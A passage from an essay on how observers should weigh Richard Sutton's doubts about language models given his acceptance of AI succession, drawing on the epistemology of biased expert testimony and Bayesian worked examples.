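No one appears to have surveyed the same researchers about both succession and language models in 2025 or 2026. Such a survey would not be hard to run, and O'Donovan and colleagues have shown that thousands of researchers will answer questions about their values.

The survey would have to separate attitudes that existing questions combine. Respondents could estimate how likely succession is, then rate how good or bad it would be if humans lived well under AI and if they died out. On language models, they could estimate the probability that a system whose training began with text prediction will pass a stated test by a stated year, and then the probability that any AI will. Someone like Sutton would give a low answer to the first and a much higher one to the second. Half of the respondents should get the technical questions first and the other half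 the questions about values, since thinking about extinction might change how people judge the technology.

The survey would also need to be large, because people who accept succession are probably rare. Suppose they make up 10% of researchers, and that 85% of them doubt language models, compared with 75% of everyone else. To detect that difference with 80% power, the survey would need about 117 people who accept succession, and so about 1,170 respondents. If 4% of those invited gave usable answers, as in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, the organisers would have to invite about 29,000 people, less than a third of the number that team invited.

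Besides the answers, the most important thing to record would be the methods each researcher works with. Reinforcement learning specialists may be both more accepting of succession and more doubtful about language models than people who train language models for a living. In that case the two attitudes would go together in the whole sample but not within each specialty, and the connection would be due to the work people do. If the attitudes still went together among people with the same specialty, employer and years in the field, that would be a stronger reason to suspect that one influences the other. The organisers could then survey the same people again a year later, after new models had appeared, to see whether those who accept succession had changed their forecasts as much as those who dread it.

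## How much weight to give such an expert's testimony

Most people can't assess Sutton's technical arguments, but they may still have to decide how far to believe him. A student choosing a research topic or an official planning for advanced AI may hear that a Turing Award winner thinks language models are the wrong place to start, and that he accepts AI succession. They would be wrong either to dismiss his arguments because of his values or to take his word without considering that his values might have affected it.

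### Refuting an argument and discounting a witness

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis named one version of it "Bulverism", after an imaginary man, Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he only says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute his opponents, because he can assume they are wrong and explain what caused their error.

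Lewis gave the example of a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has a large bank balance. Anyone who suspects wishful thinking has to check the sum. The man's wishes may help explain an error, but they matter only if the check finds one. Likewise, Sutton's point that a model with frozen weights learns nothing lasting from its users would be no stronger if it came from someone who dreads succession.

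Testimony is different because listeners rely on the speaker rather than on reasons they can check. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) imagines sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. You then lose your reason to accept the descriptions, even though you haven't learned that they are false.

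Evidence that an expert would have given the same opinion regardless of the facts can reduce the value of that opinion to nothing, but it doesn't support the opposite opinion. Someone who argues that Sutton is biased, and that language models will therefore reach general intelligence, is making Bulver's mistake.

### When the origin of a belief is a reason to doubt it

Philosophers disagree about how much it matters where a belief came from. Their standard example is the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept a distinction between two kinds of truth and that Harvard-trained ones tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed him that he probably held his view because of where he had studied.

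Katia Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, defines an irrelevant influence as something that affected a belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Every belief has such influences, so they can't all be reasons for doubt. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought they never are. If Cohen had good reasons for his view, he could count himself lucky that Oxford had inclined him towards it.

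Vavova replies with a thought experiment. You read some data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients, and the data convince you that they do. The experimenters then tell you that they used hidden visual cues to push half the participants towards that conclusion, and that they can't say which half you were in. You can't reasonably conclude that you weren't manipulated just because you believe that pets help. Before the experimenters told you about the cues, it was only possible that someone had manipulated you, but now there is a 50% chance of it.

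Vavova concludes from this that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rest on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. She rejects the stricter rule that people must prove their own reliability before believing anything, because nobody could meet it.

A desire is a more worrying influence on belief than where someone went to university, because a desire favours a particular answer. Avnur and Dion Scott-Kakures emphasised this kind of influence in "How Irrelevant Influences Bias Belief" (2015). Alex Worsnip develops the idea in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, with cases such as a billionaire who has sincerely concluded that income tax is theft. Worsnip calls a belief convenient if its truth would serve the believer's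 interests, or if holding it is comfortable, for example because it spares them a hard choice. An unbiased thinker could arrive at a convenient belief by coincidence, but coincidence becomes less plausible the more convenient beliefs the person holds.

Worsnip concludes that people should be less confident in their convenient beliefs. His opponents say that people should keep such a belief if the evidence really supports it and otherwise drop it. Worsnip answers that people who try to follow this advice will judge the evidence with the same bias that may have produced the belief. They can't detect this bias by introspection.

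Another critic, Roger White, doubts that irrelevant influences add anything to the ordinary problem of disagreement. He asks why, if intelligent people disagree, it should matter whether their opinions line up with their backgrounds. According to Worsnip, it matters because such a pattern suggests motivated reasoning on both sides, whereas scattered disagreement shows at most that somebody has made a mistake.

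By Worsnip's test, doubting language models is convenient for Sutton as the founder of a rival company, but less obviously so as someone who accepts succession. His beliefs that succession is inevitable and that it is something to be proud of are more clearly convenient, because if both are true, he never has to choose between his life's work and the interests of humanity. That is a reason to examine his case for accepting succession more closely, but it has little to do with language models.

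Dworkin's advice is also less useful to an observer than to Sutton. Sutton can check whether his evidence is as good as he thought. An observer relying on his word doesn't have that evidence, so what they know about his motives makes up a larger share of what they have to judge his claim by.

Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (2023) describes "gray cases", in which an irrelevant influence is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. He argues that it can still give the believer a practical reason to investigate further. Investigating seems the right response to Sutton's values, since there are grounds for suspecting an influence on them but little evidence of one. Schoenfield (2022) is more pessimistic, and argues that reasoning aimed at truth can't settle when to give in to doubt about one's own beliefs. An observer weighing someone else's testimony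 has an easier task, and can assign a probability to the possible bias as they would to any other uncertain fact.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and don't describe Sutton or anyone else. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that language models cannot reach general intelligence. Suppose also that an unbiased expert would say "they cannot" 80% of the time if that is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 20%, or 4. Multiplying the observer's even odds by 4 gives odds of 4 to 1, so after hearing the expert say "they cannot", the observer should raise the probability from 50% to 80%.

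Now suppose there is an even chance that the expert would say "they cannot" regardless of the evidence. The probability of hearing it is then

- 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the claim is true;
- 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if the claim is false.

The ratio falls to 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and the observer's probability rises only to 0.6.

Suppose instead that the bias runs the other way, so that there is an even chance the expert will say language models can succeed, regardless of the evidence. If this expert still says "they cannot", the bias can't be the reason. The probability of hearing this is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if it is false. The ratio is still 4, so the observer should again arrive at 0.8. People already reason this way when a company admits that its own product is faulty.

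| What the observer suspects about an expert who says "they cannot" | Likelihood ratio | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 4 | 0.80 |
| 10% chance of saying "cannot" regardless | 2.9 | 0.75 |
| 50% chance of saying "cannot" regardless | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 90% chance of saying "cannot" regardless | 1.07 | 0.52 |
| 50% chance of saying "can" regardless | 4 | 0.80 |
| 25% chance of each | 1.9 | 0.65 |

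The direction of a bias therefore matters as much as its presence. If Sutton's attitude to succession makes him eager for any AI successor, his doubts about language models go against his bias and keep their full weight. If it makes him want a successor that learns from experience, his doubts deserve less weight because they fit his bias. The last row of the table applies to an observer who can't tell which bias he has.

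A slight suspicion of bias makes little difference. Raising the chance of a fixed opinion from zero to 10% lowers the final probability only from 0.80 to 0.75. The 10% row is probably closer to the effect of Sutton's values than the 50% row, because values seem to influence experts only modestly. In every row with a suspected bias towards "cannot", the final probability stays at or above the observer's initial 50%, which illustrates the point about Bulver numerically.

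The assumption about unbiased experts matters more than any of this. If the question is so hard that even they would say "cannot" with probability 0.55 when it is true and 0.45 when it is false, the ratio is only 1.2, and their testimony has little evidential value for a bias to reduce. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi cites evidence that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, and that experts are prone to much the same biases. That can't be true of every subject, since engineers have landed people on the moon. But his warning is most plausible for judgments like forecasts about an untried technology.

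### Seeing bias in people we disagree with

An observer also has to estimate how likely the expert is to be biased, and that estimate depends partly on the observer's own views. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, who published a book on bias in 2022, points out that we tend to see bias in people we already disagree with. If I am confident that language models will succeed, I need to explain how Sutton, a distinguished researcher, could think otherwise, and bias is a convenient explanation that someone who agrees with him would not need.

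This tendency can be rational. In the worked example, two observers both start with a 50% suspicion that the expert would say "they cannot" regardless. One thinks the claim has a 10% chance of being true, and the other a 90% chance. If both apply the same rule to the expert's statement, the first should then think it 79% likely that the expert has a fixed opinion, and the second only 57%.

The first observer goes wrong if they take the resulting 79% as their starting suspicion and weigh the same statement again, which lowers the likelihood ratio from 1.5 to about 1.15. They would be defending their opinion by appealing to a bias they inferred from that same opinion. Vavova's requirement of independent reasons rules this out.

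Wishes can also distort beliefs. *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* uses a mathematical model, in which people want accurate beliefs but also want to reach certain conclusions, to explain why partisans disagree about which news sources are biased. A person who wants to keep one belief can do so by changing a related one, such as their opinion of whoever contradicts it. In a discussion of *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, one participant says that people in AI disputes claim the other side's arguments are obviously bad much more often than is true. On this view, strong disagreement between experts is a sign that one is probably overconfident.

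One precaution is to imagine the expert with the same values but the opposite technical opinion. Suppose Sutton had said that language models would soon reach general intelligence and take over from humanity, and that people should be proud of them. Critics would surely have said that he believed in language models because he wanted AI to succeed humanity. If his acceptance of succession would seem to explain either opinion, it is poor evidence of why he holds his actual opinion.

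### When the argument can replace the expert

Observers could avoid these difficulties if they could judge Sutton's arguments directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI, argues that an argument "screens off" its author's authority. The term comes from probability theory. Suppose that the truth of a claim affects how good the arguments for it are, and that the quality of the arguments affects whether experts believe it. Anyone who knows exactly how good the arguments are then learns nothing more from finding out who believes them:

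P(claim | argument, author) = P(claim | argument)

A famous geologist's surprising assertion about rocks deserves far more belief than an untrained teenager's. But if both give complete arguments and the listener can assess every step, the speaker's expertise no longer matters.

The equation implies that a reader who could fully assess Sutton's case could ignore his motives as well as his authority, including his Turing Award, his company and his opinion of humanity. Lewis's advice to settle the argument first works best for claims that people can check, such as the sum in his bank balance example.

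Few readers can evaluate arguments about AI for themselves. Goldman calls a statement in an expert's argument exoteric if a layperson can check it and esoteric if only specialists can. For example, a layperson can check that the internet holds a finite amount of text, but only a specialist can check the claim that nothing in gradient descent makes a network generalise well. Even a layperson who accepted both statements would struggle to judge how strongly they support Sutton's conclusion.

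Even someone who follows every step of an expert's argument may not know what the expert has left out. Yudkowsky accepts that people can't entirely do without authority in practice, because a good authority is more likely to know about any evidence on the other side. But an expert who wants a certain conclusion may give only sound arguments for it and omit the ones against it, and a reader who checks each argument will find nothing wrong. Hearing the expert's best-informed opponent is a better safeguard than rechecking the expert's arguments.

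### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman asks how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
2. agreement from other experts;
3. what other experts think of their competence, including degrees and prizes;
4. their interests and biases;
5. their past record.

Goldman thinks that people who can't assess an argument can still learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. He warns against judging by speed and polish, because speakers can practise both.

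Sutton's interview with Patel is only a weak test of this kind, because Patel is a well-informed journalist, not a rival researcher. Sutton had a reply to nearly everything, but some of his replies were assertions. He said it was "absolutely obvious" that animals don't learn from examples of correct behaviour, and a listener who doesn't find this obvious has to rely on his word. When Patel brought up school, Sutton admitted that he shouldn't have said "never", then said that formal schooling was an exception that nobody should base a theory on.

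He also made claims outside his own field. He told Patel that psychologists recognise no basic animal learning process called imitation. A layperson can't judge that either, but can ask a psychologist, who probably has no stake in language models.

**Reputation.** Sutton does very well on this criterion, but his reputation is for reinforcement learning, a slightly different subject from language models. Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement, because those who award it are satisfied that the person has mastered what they consider fundamental. The Turing Award shows that leading computer scientists admire Sutton's work, but not that they share his opinion of language models. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have won the same prize and disagree about where language models will lead, so it can't settle the matter. Goldman also mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental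 health professionals have much less expertise than their impressive credentials suggest.

**Interests.** Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Something other than bias may explain some of this gap, since companies may fund studies of the drugs they expect to do well. By the reasoning in the worked example, an unfavourable report funded by a company deserves particular trust.

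Sutton's company gives him an interest in language models failing. But many of the people who predict that the models will succeed work for companies that sell them, and Goldman's advice to trust the unbiased expert works only if one of the experts is unbiased. Academics who own no part of either kind of company would be better witnesses on this point.

Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares, because agreement within such a field is weak evidence. Researchers who compete for money may get used to exaggerating the evidence for their approach, particularly to outsiders. This habit could affect work on both language models and reinforcement learning, and laypeople would find it hard to detect.

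Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be a layperson's best evidence. Laypeople who can't answer a field's questions themselves can still check some of an expert's answers, because esoteric statements, which only experts can judge, can later become exoteric, so that anyone can judge them. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Many forecasts about AI work the same way. In 2015 it took expertise to judge when a program would beat the best Go players, and a year later anyone could read the answer in the newspapers.

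Sutton's record on such questions is mixed. He was right to back general methods at Go but wrong about when they would win. His surprise at how well neural networks handled language is the closest he has to a record on language models, and it counts slightly against him.

Goldman adds that a right answer is more impressive when there were countless possible wrong ones, as when engineers worked out how to land a spacecraft on the moon. Sutton's invention of temporal difference learning was an achievement of this kind, and it is strong evidence that he knows how to build systems that learn. Predicting what somebody else's system will never do is a different skill, and he has had far less chance to demonstrate it.

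### Agreement between experts

The remaining criterion is agreement. Goldman shows that counting the experts who agree can mislead a layperson, though this criterion seems the easiest to apply. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

Let X and Y stand for two experts' statements that a claim H is true. Their combined likelihood ratio is

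[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The second factor measures what Y adds to X. If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, that factor is 1 and Y adds nothing, even if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time. To add anything, Y must have some chance of noticing X's mistakes, either by working from separate evidence or by examining X's reasons critically.

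Another philosopher, John Pollock, suggested to Goldman that people may assume experts are independent unless they have evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagreed, because experts in the same field often learn from the same few people. So although 76% of surveyed AI researchers doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be, and nobody knows how much weaker.

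Agreement between people is more informative when their values are opposed, because their values can't easily explain it. In the worked example, the answer "cannot" had a ratio of 1.5 from an expert with a suspected bias towards "cannot", and 4 from one with a suspected bias towards "can". If both say "cannot", and they are otherwise independent, the combined ratio is 6 and the observer's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.86. Two independent experts with a suspected bias towards "cannot" would raise it to only 0.69. If one of them repeated the other, it would rise to only 0.60, the same as with one expert.

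Steven Byrnes shares Sutton's doubts about language models, even though he fears the kind of AI that Sutton hopes for. But both think that intelligence depends on continual reinforcement learning, and if that is wrong, they could both be wrong about language models for the same reason. A more useful witness would differ from Sutton in training as well as values, for example a researcher who had built language models for years, owned shares in a company that sells them, and still expected them to fall short.

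### A procedure for observers

A layperson can do most of the following in an afternoon, with an expert's published statements.

1. **Separate the technical claims from the evaluative ones.** "Other systems will overtake language models" is a technical claim, and "people should be proud of their successors" is an evaluative one. Expertise in computer science is a reason to defer only on the first.
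2. **Look for dated probabilities, and for what would change the expert's mind.** A probability lets listeners apply their own view of which mistakes would be worst. An expert who can name a result that would change their opinion is less likely to have a fixed one.
3. **Check earlier forecasts.** The most relevant ones concern the same technology, and it helps to know how surprising the right answers were at the time.
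4. **Find experts with the opposite values, and see where they agree.** Then check whether they share teachers, methods or employers, because any of these could explain the agreement.

The second step of the procedure is the hardest to apply to Sutton, because he has given no probabilities for language models in particular. A reporter could ask him how likely language models are, by 2030, to pass the office-job test described earlier, and which result in the next twelve months would double that probability. An observer would learn more from his answers than from any further questions about his attitude to humanity.

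For now, it is reasonable to count Sutton's doubts as modest evidence. They deserve weight mainly because he knows learning systems deeply, but he also has a stake in an alternative and no track record on this exact question, which are the main reasons to discount them. His acceptance of succession justifies only a small further discount, because nobody has shown that it makes him more doubtful.

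### Using Sutton's doubts as reassurance

Sutton, one of the founders of modern AI, doubts that language models can reach general intelligence, but he thinks something else will. None of the four steps in his argument for succession depends on language models. His doubts might justify governments in waiting to prepare for general intelligence, but only if nothing else is likely to reach it in the meantime.

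Another invented example shows the effect of accepting only half of what Sutton says. An official thinks there is a 30% chance that language models reach general intelligence by 2040 and, if they don't, a 20% chance that another approach does. The total chance is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44%. If the official fully accepts Sutton's view of language models and changes nothing else, the total falls to 20%. But Sutton also gives a 50% chance that people will understand intelligence by 2040. If the official treats that as a forecast of general intelligence and accepts it too, the total rises to 50%, above the original 44%.

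Sutton's criticisms may deserve more trust than his dates, because it is easier to see what is wrong with an existing method than to predict when somebody will invent a better one. If so, the official would be right to settle on something near 20%. But the low figure for other approaches would be the official's own, and citing Sutton in support of it would be misleading.

If Sutton is right, the official may also need to prepare for systems that learn from their own experience and keep changing while people use them. Safety measures designed for language models may not work on such systems, and Byrnes thinks Sutton has no workable plan for making them safe. An official who believed both men would have a reason to move some money from language models to the study of these systems, but no reason to spend less overall.
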